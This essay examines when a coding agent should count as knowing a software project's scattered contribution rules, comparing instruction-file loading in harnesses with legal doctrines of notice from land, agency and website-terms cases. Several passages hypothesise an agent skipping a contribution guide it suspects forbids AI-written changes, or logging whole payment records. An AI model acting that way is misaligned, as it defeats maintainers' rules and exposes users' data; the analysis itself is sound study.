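# When a coding agent should be held to have known a project's scattered rules

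## Where are a project's rules written, and which of them reach a coding agent?

Software projects set rules for the people who change them. Some concern the code, such as indenting with four spaces or never editing a certain file by hand. Others concern conduct, such as running the tests before submitting a change or disclosing that an AI helped. Projects rarely keep all these rules in one document. They are spread across guides, templates, settings files and code comments, and human newcomers have always learned many of them by breaking one and being corrected by a reviewer. Coding agents, AI systems that take on a whole programming task, now make some of the changes, and they too can break rules they never read. Whether such a breach should count against an agent depends on how hard it ought to have looked. Law and philosophy have long asked the same question about what a person "should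 have known". For agents, the answer starts with which text was in the model's context and what it would have taken to add the rest.

### What a coding agent has in front of it

A *repository* stores a project's code, documentation, configuration and history. Many public repositories are hosted on GitHub, where an outsider can propose a change by submitting a *pull request*, which contains the change and a description of it. The project's maintainers review the pull request and then accept or close it.

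A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a task. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, describe it as a loop. A program around the model, called the *harness*, sends it the task. The model replies, often with a request to use a tool, such as searching the code for a word or running the tests. The harness carries out the request, in some setups after asking the user's permission, and sends the model the conversation so far with the result added. The loop ends when the model replies that the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses.

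It makes sense to ask whether a coding agent was diligent because it works in a loop and can use search and file-reading tools to open nearly anything in the repository. Older coding assistants completed the line a developer was typing, and the editor chose the text they worked from, so nobody could fault them for not opening a contribution guide.

A coding agent's *context window* is the text its model can use when choosing the next step. The window holds a limited number of tokens (fragments of words), either 200,000 or one million in Claude Code sessions. Every rule the agent reads takes up some of that space, alongside the code and the test output. A rule that is on disk but not in the window doesn't affect what the model does next, though the model may happen to guess it.

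### Instruction files, which harnesses load by themselves

Projects that want agents to see their rules mostly write them in an *instruction file*, a plain text file with a standard name and location. The two common names are AGENTS.md, an open format that many tools support, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Code.

Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories on 27 November 2026, excluding forks and archived projects. That is roughly 70 times the figure of about 20,000 for August 2025. The earlier figure is uncertain because it comes from the format's own website, which showed "over 20k" until December 2025, although Robbes and colleagues had found some 37,500 files in their own search that October. Measured from that higher count, the increase is still about 37-fold.

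Many established projects, though still a minority, have an instruction file for coding agents. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked all 22,854 repositories that GitHub's search returned in thirteen programming languages with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and recent activity. On 16 October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most-starred. Including the other instruction formats on Zarzycki's list raises the overall share only to 29.1%. In the remaining seven in ten, an agent probably starts work without having seen any rules the project has.

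A harness may also fail to load a rules file that the project has, because each harness has its own loading procedure. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code starts by loading every CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user launched it and in all folders above, outermost first. It loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the agent reads or edits another file there. Claude Code has accepted AGENTS.md only since 18 September 2026, and by default it reads that file only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the starting folder or above. A CLAUDE.local.md, a private file that a developer keeps on one machine and never shares, counts as a CLAUDE.md for this check, so a user's personal notes can cause Claude Code to skip the project's AGENTS.md for that user without warning.

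According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* (May 2026 version), Codex builds its chain of instructions once per run, reading at most one file per folder from the top of the repository down to the folder where the user launched it. Suppose a project keeps special rules in an AGENTS.md inside a payments subfolder. Codex loads those rules if the user starts it in that subfolder, but not if the user starts it at the top, unless the model later opens the file itself. Claude Code, started at the top of the same repository, would add the file when the agent first opened something in the subfolder, provided no CLAUDE.md took precedence. By Sharma's count, about half of the 1.4 million AGENTS.md files are in subfolders, and the other 719,000 are at the top of a repository.

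GitHub's own agent recognises the widest range of file names. *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists AGENTS.md at the top level and in subfolders, two Copilot formats, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, complains that the format standardises only the file's name, since each harness still has its own way of finding, combining and interpreting the files. Sarajčić makes a rival kind of tool and dislikes the format altogether, but the vendors' documentation supports this complaint.

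Most top-level instruction files fit easily within the agents' size limits. The median set of instructions in Zarzycki's census has 818 words, and even at the 90th percentile it has about 3,000, perhaps 20 KB. Claude Code loads a launch-time file whole unless it exceeds 4 MiB, in which case it skips the file. For files that load on demand, the model gets only the first 40,000 characters in a session with the smaller window, and 150,000 or 200,000 with the larger one depending on the model, plus a note to read the rest. Codex stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB, and because it works from the top folder downwards, it leaves out the rules closest to the work first. Anthropic recommends staying under 200 lines because models follow long files less consistently.

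A coding agent can load a project's instruction files and still not follow them. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration", and a project that needs to guarantee a rule is followed has to use a mechanism that blocks violations whatever the model does.

### Everything else, which the agent has to open

Most of the older places for rules get no automatic treatment.

The README introduces a project to visitors and often includes how to build and test it. The contribution guide, usually CONTRIBUTING.md, is where a human contributor would ordinarily look for the rules on submitting changes. Neither Claude Code nor Codex loads either file by default, but a project or user can change this. Codex accepts a list of extra file names to treat as instructions, and a CLAUDE.md can import other files with a special marker. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a CLAUDE.md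 tells the agent to read another file without using the marker, the model sees that file only if it opens it. Zarzycki found 1,540 repositories where CLAUDE.md defers to AGENTS.md, but that count includes imports, links and plain pointers, which do not have the same effect.

A pull-request template is the form GitHub shows to anyone who opens a pull request in the browser. An agent that submits from the command line may never see it. Some templates contain real obligations in places a reader could mistake for boilerplate. WordPress's template requires contributors to disclose which AI tools they used and to what extent, and *Changeset 62049* (desrosj, 2026) added an example disclosure to that passage. The whole passage is inside an HTML comment, which a browser does not display on the finished page. Claude Code strips such comments from a CLAUDE.md before passing the file to the model, so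 a rule written in one there would be lost.

Configuration files hold rules that programs can check. A *linter*, for example, scans code for patterns that the project forbids in the linter's settings. An agent can learn one of these rules without opening the settings file, by running the linter and reading the error. Comments in the code are the most scattered source of rules. They sit beside the lines they concern, so they only help someone working on those lines.

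Some rules are not in the project's code repository. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, collected 455 AI-related rules from 102 open-source communities and recorded where each one was. Some were on project websites or in a separate repository, where an agent working on a local copy would not find them. The researchers excluded these rules from their tests, but the agents still opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5% of unaided runs.

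### Rules, advice and description

An agent that opens a file still has to work out which sentences bind it. A *project rule* here means a requirement or prohibition that a project places on those who change it. The contribution guide of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, mixes rules with advice and description. The requirement that contributors who use AI disclose how they used it is a rule. The suggestion that contributors "consider" giving reviewers write access to their branch is advice. The sentence "Tensors store data in row-major order" is a description, though code that contradicts it will produce wrong results.

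In Zarzycki's census, 98.2% of repositories with instruction files include at least one rule in them. On average, 52.6% of the statements in a repository's instruction files are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and 17.6% are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. The census has no separate category for advice, so recommendations were probably counted as rules, and strict requirements likely make up less than half of the statements.

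The boundary is also blurry in practice. Language models did the sorting, and a human who checked 60 statements agreed with them on rule versus description about 82–83% of the time. Directives are most often plain imperatives with no "must" or "never", and 74.0% come without a reason, so a reader cannot easily tell whether "Use the date helper" is an absolute requirement or one maintainer's taste.

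### How llama.cpp spreads its AI rules

Yang and colleagues use llama.cpp to show how one policy can be split across several files. In their account, the rules on refusing work and handing it back to a human are in AGENTS.md, which a harness will load. The rules on disclosing AI help and verifying the change are in the contribution guide and the pull-request template, which an agent has to decide to open.

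In spring 2026, llama.cpp's `AGENTS.md` required agents to stop if a user asked them to fix an issue, and to guide the user towards fixing it instead. It also required disclosure of AI use and linked to the contribution guide more than once. An agent that saw only `AGENTS.md` would have known about disclosure, but not that contributors must run the full set of automatic checks on their own machine before publishing. That requirement was in `CONTRIBUTING.md`, along with one for a comprehensive manual review of any AI-generated code. At the start of that year, `pull_request_template.md` was a single line asking people to read the guide.

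In June 2026 the llama.cpp maintainers rewrote AGENTS.md. The new version referred readers to the pull-request template for disclosure and listed the contribution guide among resources that agents should load as needed, "to conserve context space". This complicates any claim that a diligent agent reads everything first, because the maintainers asked agents to limit their reading while keeping binding rules in one of the listed documents. They did, however, ask agents to confirm that first-time contributors have read the guide, which puts at least part of the reading on the human.

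### Five rules and one bug

An invented case makes it easier to compare answers. A user starts a coding agent in the top folder of a payments library with 2,000 files. The user asks it to fix a bug that gives some payments the wrong date, and to open a pull request. The request mentions no rules. The library has at least these five:

1. AGENTS.md, in the top folder, requires contributors to run all the tests.
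2. CONTRIBUTING.md requires them to disclose AI help in the pull request.
3. A comment at the head of the file with the bug warns that a program generates this file from a template, and that changes belong in the template.
4. A configuration file bans a certain import, meaning that code in this library may not load one particular outside package.
5. A comment in a module that the task never touches forbids writing account numbers to the logs, anywhere in the library.

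The vendors' documentation establishes how the first two rules would reach an agent, but for the others we have to reason from how agents work. Rule 1 is in the context window from the start, unless the harness is Claude Code and some kind of CLAUDE.md takes its place. Rule 2 is in a separate file whose name any experienced contributor would recognise, but the model has to open the file to see it. Rule 3 is at the top of the file the agent must edit, but an agent that jumps from a search result to the faulty line may read only the lines around it and miss the rule. If it then corrects the date in place, the tests may well pass, but the fix will be lost the next time someone regenerates the file.

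Rule 4 may never come up. If the agent does use the banned package because it handles dates well, a linter would flag it, provided that the agent runs the linter and that "all the tests" includes it. Rule 5 is harder to discover. Suppose the agent adds a log line to see what the date function receives, prints the whole payment record, and leaves the line in. Nothing in the file, the guide or the test results would reveal the rule. To find the comment, the agent would have to either search for the right words, which requires suspecting that such a rule exists, or read the whole library. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per file, reading the library would take two million tokens, twice the larger of Claude Code's two context windows.

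All five project rules are written down and apply to the change. Which of them should the agent be held responsible for?

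## What does the law mean by saying that someone should have known?

Lawyers treat this as a question of *notice*. A person has notice of a fact when the law treats them as aware of it, whether or not they were. Courts developed the rules for people who buy land, act for others, insure ships or click through websites. None of the cases below concerns a repository, so they apply to one only by analogy, and the analogy holds better in some places than in others.

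In the older, legal sense of the word, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the *principal*, and under the principal's control, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. A coding agent works for its user in a roughly similar way, but calling a program an agent doesn't make it one in law.

### Having the clues, or having a duty to look

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, defines notice in section 1.04(4). A person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty they owe to someone else.

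"Should know" differs from "reason to know" in that it involves a duty to find things out. A person has reason to know a fact if the facts they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains the difference with an estate agent called Dora, who inspects a building she is selling for a client and notices small piles of sawdust around the foundation. She knows that this is a sign of termites, but she doesn't want to delay the sale, so she looks no further. Dora has reason to know that the building probably has termites. If she had never inspected the building, she would have seen no sawdust from which to infer termites, but she might still be someone who should know about them if she owed her client or the buyer a duty to inspect.

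The difference between "should know" and "reason to know" mattered in a Montana case. A woman leased her house to a family with several dogs of pit bull ancestry. One of them escaped and bit a neighbour's daughter in July 2011, then bit her younger sister in October. The girls' father sued the tenants and the landlord, who inspected the house two or three times a month and occasionally slept there. He argued that she should have known the dogs were vicious. Justice Rice (2015), in *Knapton Ex Rel. E.K. v. Monk*, wrote that this was the wrong standard. A landlord is liable in such a case only if she knew or had reason to know of the danger, and "reason to know" does not require her to investigate. The claim against the landlord failed because there was no evidence that anyone had told her about the first bite, and the dogs had been affectionate with her. Under a "should know" standard, the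 court would have had to consider what a careful landlord would have asked.

Some bodies of law leave out the duty to investigate. Under the general definition in Florida's version of the Uniform Commercial Code (*Notice; knowledge*, Florida Statutes, 2025), a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from the circumstances they are aware of. The definition does not list "should know" as a way to have notice.

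Even textbooks can confuse "reason to know" with "should know". Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, imagines a principal, Bligh, who sends Ahab to buy whale blubber and ship it on the *Peerless*. Bligh then texts Ahab to use another ship, but Ahab has let his phone battery run down and reads the message only after the blubber is on board. Kleinberger writes that Ahab had "reason to know" of the new instruction. But nothing Ahab had seen suggested that the plan had changed. A reasonable person in his job would have kept the phone working, so "should know" describes his situation better.

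A coding agent comes closest to actual knowledge of a rule when the rule is in its context window, as the payments library's rule about running all the tests is once the harness has loaded AGENTS.md. If a private CLAUDE.local.md causes Claude Code to skip that file, the agent is a little like Ahab, because the maintainers sent the instruction and it never arrived. But the model did not let the battery run down, as Ahab did. Other people set up the file loading before the model received any input.

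Whether the agent *should* know the library's other rules depends on whether it has a duty to look, and it isn't obvious who it would owe that duty to. Under another section of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent must comply with lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal designates. If the user is one of the library's maintainers, the project's rules are close to being such instructions. If the user is an outsider, the maintainers are third parties, so a duty to read their rules has to come from what the user wants, which presumably includes getting the pull request accepted. Most project rules are also not law, and the usual penalty for breaking one is a correction from a reviewer or a closed pull request.

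### What a recorded deed does to a buyer who never looks

Land records produce the strictest kind of notice. Justice Kourlis (2003), in *Franklin Bank, N.A. v. Bowling*, describes three kinds that Colorado courts recognise. A buyer has *actual notice* when they know about someone else's claim to the land. A buyer has *constructive notice* when the claimant has properly recorded the claim in a public office, because the law treats every later buyer as knowing about it. A buyer has *inquiry notice* when they knew, or should have known, facts that would have led to the claim if investigated. The law then treats the buyer as knowing everything that a reasonable investigation would have revealed. Many courts treat inquiry notice as a type of constructive notice, but the Colorado court finds this misleading because inquiry notice depends on facts outside the records.

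Suppose Ann sells a house to Ben. Ben takes the deed to the county clerk, who files a copy and enters it in two alphabetical indexes, one by the seller's name and one by the buyer's. Ben later borrows money against the house, and the lender records the mortgage, which the clerk lists under Ben's name. When Cara wants to buy the house from Ben, she or a title company looks up everyone who has owned it, each for a set period, and reads the documents under those names. This search would turn up the mortgage. If Cara buys the house without searching, the mortgage still binds her.

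It seems fair to be this strict with Cara because the search is limited. She has to visit only one office and look up a short list of names. Her duty ends roughly where a standard search of the index would end, though courts disagree about exactly where that is.

In *Franklin Bank*, two creditors had won court judgments worth about $84,000 against Grady Merritt and recorded them in the Colorado county where he owned a condominium under the name "T. Grady Merritt". A recorded judgment contains the debtor's name but doesn't describe any land, so people can find it only by searching for the name. Merritt transferred his share to his wife, who sold the condominium. The buyers' title company searched under "T. Grady Merritt", missed the judgments and insured the title as clear.

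Two lower courts sided with the buyers. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that someone who writes a first initial and a full middle name may well go by the middle name. A careful searcher would therefore have looked under "Grady Merritt" as well. But the court declined to adopt one treatise's proposal to require searches for every abbreviation and similar-sounding name. The buyers could still claim on their title insurance, so the loss would probably fall on the professionals who had done the search.

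Even a recorded deed can be impossible to find by searching under the known owners' names, because an earlier link in the chain of owners is missing from the records. Lawyers call this a *wild deed*. A New Mexico case, *Mabie-Lowrey Hardware Co. v. Ross*, fits this description. Justice Compton recounted it in his dissent in *Sawyer v. Barton* (Sadler, 1951). Dock Townsend sold some land to someone named Toole, who sold it to the hardware company. The company recorded its deed promptly, but nobody recorded Toole's until nearly two years after Townsend made it. Meanwhile, Townsend sold the same land again, to Tom Ross. Anyone searching under Townsend's name would have concluded that he still owned it. The company's deed was indexed under Toole, a name Ross had no reason to look up. The court decided for Ross.

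Recording a document in the wrong office can also fail to give notice. According to a note to *Section 70-1-2* of the New Mexico Statutes (2019), records at the federal land office did not give the buyer of an oil and gas lease constructive notice of an earlier transfer.

A repository has no clerk or official index. The closest substitute is the convention that contributors look for rules in the README, CONTRIBUTING.md and now AGENTS.md, usually in the top folder. A coding agent can check those places in a few steps, so there is a reasonable case for treating a rule in one of them as binding on anyone who submits a change, like a properly recorded deed. That would cover the payments library's requirement to disclose AI help, which is in CONTRIBUTING.md. *Franklin Bank* suggests allowing for small variations. An agent that looks for `CONTRIBUTING.md` should notice `docs/contributing.rst`,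 but it need not try every file name that a maintainer might have invented.

The library's ban on logging account numbers is closer to a wild deed, because an ordinary search starting from the task would not find the comment that contains it. The AI rules that Yang and colleagues found on project websites or in a separate repository resemble the lease records in the federal office.

The comparison has two weak points. Full-text search can find any sentence in a repository, while a county index lists documents only by people's names, so fewer project rules are impossible to find. But recording gets its legal force from a statute that tells everyone where to record and where to look, and no such statute exists for contribution guides.

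### Documents that mention other documents

Project files often refer to one another, and New Mexico's courts have faced a similar problem with deeds. In *Taylor v. Hanchett Oil Co* (Zinn, 1933), a recorded deed referred to an unrecorded escrow agreement, in which a third party holds something until certain conditions are met. The court held that the deed gave constructive notice of the agreement.

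In *Camino Real Enters., Inc. v. Ortega*, Chief Justice Scarborough (1988) relied on that decision in a case about a building lot in Las Cruces. An early owner had agreed, on behalf of all later owners, to pay a share of the cost of improvements to the subdivision. The Ortegas bought the lot in 1985, and none of the deeds through which it had passed to them mentioned the agreement. It was recorded only as an attachment to a contract of sale between the original developer and the company that later sued. The Ortegas' title company found the contract but did not read all the attachments. The trial court decided for the Ortegas, but the New Mexico Supreme Court reversed and held that the agreement bound them.

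The opinion uses its terms loosely, describing the issue as inquiry notice but concluding that the Ortegas had constructive notice. Under either term, a searcher who has found the right document must also read its attachments.

A hint in a deed does not always count as notice. In a decision by McGhee (1957), the same court held that an exception in the buyers' deed (a clause that holds something back from a sale) did not give them constructive notice of an earlier, unrecorded deed from the same seller.

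These cases apply well to repositories, because a link is a kind of reference and an agent can usually follow it with one file read. A coding agent that had llama.cpp's spring 2026 AGENTS.md in its context window, with its links to the contribution guide, was in much the same position as the Ortegas' title company. By the reasoning in *Camino Real*, the agent would count as knowing the guide's rule about automatic checks, even if it never opened the guide.

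The reasoning gets weaker as the number of references grows. A README that links to 60 documents cannot oblige every contributor to read them all. The property cases also don't help much with llama.cpp's later advice to load the guide only as needed, because land sellers don't tell buyers to skip attachments to save time.

### Facts that call for a question

A buyer can have inquiry notice even if no document prompts an inquiry. Justice Martinez (2005), in *Martinez v. Affordable Housing Network, Inc*, considered all three kinds of notice in a single sale. The homeowners, who share the judge's surname, had fallen behind on their mortgages. A company posing as a non-profit persuaded them to sign a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever interest the signer has without guaranteeing that the signer has any. The company had agreed to leave the deed with a third party until the mortgages were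 paid or about to be. Instead, it recorded the deed and, the next day, transferred the property to a group of investors for $25,000.

The investors had no actual notice of the fraud. They had no constructive notice either, because the records at the time showed the couple as the owners and did not mention the company's unrecorded deed. But they knew that the people living in the house were not the sellers, that the house was changing hands by two quitclaim deeds in a row, and that it still carried mortgages of $112,646. The court found that these facts together would have made an ordinary buyer suspicious, and that reasonable questions would have exposed the fraud. The investors therefore lost the protection given to innocent purchasers. The court also restated that the law does not impute notice to a buyer if a reasonable search would have been futile.

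In New Mexico, a buyer has to be more than ordinarily careless to be held to have known something. The main dispute in *Sawyer v. Barton* was over mineral rights that U. D. Sawyer wanted to buy from a widow and her children. His lawyer found a recorded deed in which the widow had sold Barton a quarter of the minerals when, according to the records, she owned only a sixteenth. The lawyer concluded that she had sold more than she owned. In fact, her children had signed their shares over to her in a deed that Barton held and had not recorded.

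Neither Sawyer nor his lawyer asked Barton about it during almost two years of negotiations, although Barton lived within twenty miles of the lawyer. The court ruled, by three votes to two, that Sawyer should be treated as knowing what Barton would have told him. Sadler wrote that the failure to ask amounted to "gross or culpable negligence", which is the degree of negligence New Mexico requires. The dissenters thought this was too much to expect, since perhaps fifty people held mineral interests in the land and Sawyer could hardly contact them all. Sadler answered that Sawyer had needed to ask only Barton, because only Barton's deed was odd.

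Knowledge of a trade custom can also be enough. In the English case *Whitbread v. Boulnois*, a wine merchant took a mortgage from a London publican. London brewers commonly lent money to the publicans they supplied and kept the title deeds as security. The merchant knew about this custom and knew that the publican owed his brewer money, but he never asked the brewer. The judge treated this as evidence of bad faith and upheld the brewer's claim.

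A coding agent preparing a pull request is in a similar position to the wine merchant. The model behind it has almost certainly seen many contribution guides in training and can describe what they usually contain. If the agent lists the top folder, sees CONTRIBUTING.md and submits the change without opening the file, it's hard to argue that it had no reason to ask.

Inquiry notice could also reach rules in less conventional places, such as a warning at the top of a file. An agent that jumps to the faulty line in the payments library may miss that warning. But if the code around the bug looks repetitive, like machine output, or the next folder contains a template with almost the same name, the agent has reason to investigate, and the obvious way to do so is to read the top of the file.

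The ban on logging account numbers is harder to classify. It resembles a wild deed in its location, but the act it forbids is suspicious in itself. Many developers would hesitate before printing a whole payment record to a log, and that hesitation is a reason to search the library for "log" or "account number". So an agent might have inquiry notice of this rule when it adds the log line, but not when it only corrects a date.

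Land purchases, however, are rare and expensive, so a few days of questions add little to the cost. A coding agent may make dozens of small changes in a day, in code full of oddities that mean nothing. If it had a duty to investigate every oddity, it would rarely finish anything. Requiring gross negligence, as New Mexico does, is one way to set a higher threshold.

### Looking carefully and finding nothing

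In *Williamson v. Brown* (1857), a buyer had heard enough about an unrecorded mortgage to have a duty to ask about it. He made every inquiry that the information called for but did not discover the mortgage. The mortgage holder argued that information creating a duty to inquire counts as notice even if the inquiry fails, because the law presumes that a proper inquiry would succeed.

New York's highest court disagreed and ordered a new trial. It accepted that the presumption is absolute for recorded deeds, so a buyer is bound by one even if he proves that he never saw it. But when a buyer has information that ought to prompt questions, the presumption is only an inference that he either learned the truth or was negligent. He can rebut it by showing that he searched with proper diligence and still did not learn the truth. The court reasoned that it made no sense to tell buyers to inquire and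 then treat them as if they had not.

One of the precedents it relied on was an English case, *Jones v. Smith*. A man borrowing against his land told the lender about a marriage settlement, but assured him that it affected only the wife's property. The lender insisted on seeing the document. The couple said a relative had it, and asking for it would offend an elderly aunt they hoped to inherit from. The husband promised to try to get it but never did. The settlement turned out to cover the land, but the court held that the lender did not have notice of it, because he had made every reasonable effort to see it.

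*Williamson* suggests treating two rules that a coding agent might miss differently. If we treat a conventional file like a recorded deed, an agent that overlooks the disclosure rule in CONTRIBUTING.md can't defend itself by showing that it searched hard elsewhere. But if the agent wonders whether it may log payment records, reads the usual files, searches for a few sensible terms and finds nothing, *Williamson* would excuse it, even though the rule was in the repository.

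Diligence might be easier to prove now than in 1857, since many harnesses record each search the agent runs and each file it opens. But somebody still has to decide which searches were good enough, and coding agents have no equivalent of the published standards that title examiners have for this.

### Refusing to look

A person who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it is guilty of *wilful blindness*. English judges also call this "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen in 1801 so that he would not see his superiors' signal to retreat. DeMott points out that if the law counted only actual knowledge, agents would have a good reason to ignore facts that they or their principals would rather not know.

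The English cases DeMott cites are about marine insurance. Insurers may refuse to pay if a shipowner knowingly sent an unfit ship to sea, and an owner who suspected the ship was unfit but avoided asking is treated as having known. In *Manifest Shipping v. Uni-Polaris* (2001), insurers made this argument after a ship fire and lost. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, required proof that the owners had suspected the problem and decided not to check, and held that even serious carelessness was not enough.

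Courts draw fairly fine distinctions between these states of mind. DeMott quotes an English list of five, which ranks wilfully shutting one's eyes to the obvious directly below actual knowledge and well above knowing something that would prompt an honest and reasonable person to inquire.

A coding agent comes close to wilful blindness if it notes in its reasoning that the contribution guide might forbid AI-written changes and then submits one without checking. A user who suspects the same thing and tells the agent not to read the guide comes even closer. An agent that never thinks of the guide is not wilfully blind. Yang and colleagues found that the agents they tested rarely opened the relevant policy file, so this alone doesn't show that the agents were avoiding anything. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of why it acted, so an incriminating sentence in it is weaker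 evidence than a similar note by a shipowner.

### Terms that the publisher has to show

Website owners would like their terms of use to work like recorded deeds, binding everyone because everyone could have found them. When the visitor is a consumer, US courts have generally required more than that. (Cases about automated visitors raise further problems.)

The leading decision is *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), from the federal appeals court in New York. Several people had downloaded a free program from Netscape's website by clicking a button. The licence, which required users to take disputes to private arbitration rather than to court, was behind a link that they could see only if they scrolled past the button. Netscape argued that the link was enough to put them on notice. The court held that a reasonably prudent user would not have learned about the terms before clicking. Users could perhaps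 tell that the page continued below the button, but that gave them no reason to look for a contract there.

Two 2025 decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, apply a two-part test when a user doesn't actually know about a website's terms. The website must display the terms, or a link to them, in a reasonably conspicuous way, and the user must do something that unambiguously signals agreement.

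In *Chabolla v. ClassPass*, a woman signed up for a trial of a fitness subscription through three screens, each with a sentence about the terms of use. She later sued over automatic renewal charges. The majority found the sentence on the first screen too inconspicuous, and held that the other screens did not make it clear that pressing the button meant accepting the terms. ClassPass therefore could not force her into arbitration. Judge Bybee dissented because he thought the screens gave her enough notice. He warned that small differences in design would now produce opposite rulings, and that companies, unsure which designs courts would accept, would use only the few that are certainly safe, such as making every user tick a box.

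*Godun v. JustAnswer* followed within two months. The plaintiffs had paid a small fee to ask an expert a question online and found themselves enrolled in a monthly subscription. They had seen several versions of the company's payment pages, and the court held that none of these versions had produced a binding agreement to arbitrate.

These decisions put most of the burden on whoever writes the terms, whereas a recorded deed puts it on the reader. A repository is more like a website than a county land office in one respect, since it has no official place to look. If projects had to meet the *Specht* standard, a rule in an AGENTS.md that the harness loads would easily meet it, but a comment in an unrelated module would not. A sentence in the contribution guide might, depending on whether something the agent had already seen pointed to it.

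A coding agent's situation differs considerably, though. Small grey type can hide a sentence from a person, but not from a model that receives the page as plain text. For a coding agent, a rule is conspicuous if it is in the context window or if something in the window leads to it. The courts were also deciding whether someone had agreed to a contract, whereas maintainers can reject a change that breaks their rules whether or not the contributor agreed to anything. And unlike a consumer who wants a free download, the coding agent has a professional task and the tools to search for its requirements.

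Bybee's warning does apply to repositories. If only conspicuous rules counted, cautious maintainers would move every rule into AGENTS.md, the one place where it would probably count. Each rule would then take up context window space in every task, including the many where it is irrelevant.

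## Does a machine know what it could have looked up?

The people who sued Netscape had each downloaded its program from the website once, and there was no proof that they had seen the terms. A company that sends a program to the same website every day has many more chances to notice its terms. In two early cases, US courts held such companies to terms that nobody had clicked to accept.

### Robots that kept coming back

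Register.com sold internet domain names. Under its contract with ICANN, the body that administers the domain name system, it had to let anyone look up who had registered a name and how to contact them. Verio, a web design company, wrote a program that made these look-ups in bulk every day, so that it could sell its services to people with new websites. Each answer came with a notice. Under the later version of this notice, anyone submitting a query agreed not to use the data for mass advertising by post, email or telephone. Verio argued that it had never agreed to this, because it saw the notice only after it had the data.

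Judge Leval (2004), in *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.*, accepted that this argument might have worked for one query or a few scattered ones. He rejected it for Verio because the company received the notice every day and admitted that it knew the terms. He compared Verio to a man who takes an apple from a roadside stand, bites into it, and sees the price only as he turns to leave. The man may well owe nothing for that apple. But if he comes back several times a day for more, he can't keep refusing to pay on the ground that he sees the sign only as he leaves.

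The decision is a little weaker than it looks. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, so it asked only whether Register.com was likely to win. Judge Fred Parker, who was first assigned the opinion, changed his mind while drafting it and concluded that the two companies might never have formed a contract. He died before the decision, and the remaining two judges printed his draft as an appendix.

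Because Verio admitted what it knew, the case leaves open whether repeated visits would be enough on their own. The judge in *Cairo, Inc. v. Crossmedia Services, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2005) went further. Cairo ran a search engine for sales in local shops, and its robots gathered the details from retailers' online circulars, some of which CrossMedia hosted. Nearly all of CrossMedia's pages carried a notice that visitors who continued agreed to the terms of use, which banned robots and required disputes to be heard in Chicago courts. Cairo's robots could not read the terms and did not report them back. CrossMedia complained by letter on 1 November 2004, and eleven days later Cairo sued in California, asking the court to declare that it had done nothing wrong.

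The judge dismissed the case because Cairo had brought it in the wrong place. He relied mainly on Cairo's actual knowledge, since it admitted that it had known about the terms since the day before the letter. He added that Cairo's "repeated and automated use" of the pages could justify imputing knowledge to it even before then. This second ground rests on repetition alone, but the judge did not need it. It also stretches the precedent, because Verio's staff knew about the notice, while Cairo said that nobody at Cairo had known about the terms. The ruling decided only where the case should be heard, and the court marked it "not for citation".

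Eric Goldman, a scholar of internet law, called this use of the precedent "troubling" in *Cairo v. Crossmedia Services*. He thinks the apple stand example mixes up contract law and restitution. A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, whereas restitution can make people pay for a benefit whether or not they agreed to a price. He also pointed out that if repetition were enough, every search engine would be bound by the terms of every website its crawler revisits. He thought the result made sense only if Cairo had aimed its robot at particular sites.

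A coding agent is closer to an aimed robot than to a search engine's crawler, because a user starts it in one repository to change that repository. But the agent may start a session without what the user learned from the last one. Suppose the maintainers of the payments library close a pull request and point the user to the disclosure rule in CONTRIBUTING.md. The next day, the user starts a new session on another bug, and the agent again fails to disclose AI help. If the harness has saved nothing, the new session starts without the maintainers' comment in its context window, so the agent is like a first-time visitor to the apple stand, while the user who read the comment is the returning visitor. *Cairo* supports this view, since the judge imputed knowledge to the company and not to its robots.

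A warning about one rule may not count as notice of the others. The law firm Proskauer describes a case in which a seller of industrial machines alleged that it had told a competitor not to copy its listings. The court still found that the competitor lacked notice of the website's terms. By analogy, when a maintainer tells a user not to send AI-written fixes, that does not tell the user about the rest of the contribution guide.

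### Copying the terms without reading them

Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, would impute much more knowledge. The paper considers bots that collect training data for AI models, typically by copying every page of a website. Atkinson argues that if a bot copies a page of terms that forbid this, the company that deployed it has actual notice of the terms, however small the link to them was. It's no defence that the bot didn't understand the terms, because terms can bind people who don't understand them either. Programming the bot to skip the page doesn't help, since the company would have to know about the terms to avoid them. Atkinson regards bots as tools and holds the company responsible for what they do, just as a construction worker is responsible for whatever the hammer hits.

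Atkinson's argument goes too far if applied literally to coding agents. It treats a bot's copying of a page as equivalent to a person's reading it, but a coding agent usually works on a full copy of the repository, and a file can sit on the disk without ever entering the context window. If copying amounted to notice, the user would have actual notice of all five of the payments library's rules, including the logging ban in a module that nobody has looked at, before the agent had opened any files. Once an agent has opened CONTRIBUTING.md, though, the argument is hard to reject. It would be odd to excuse the agent for ignoring a sentence that would count against a person who had skimmed the same page.

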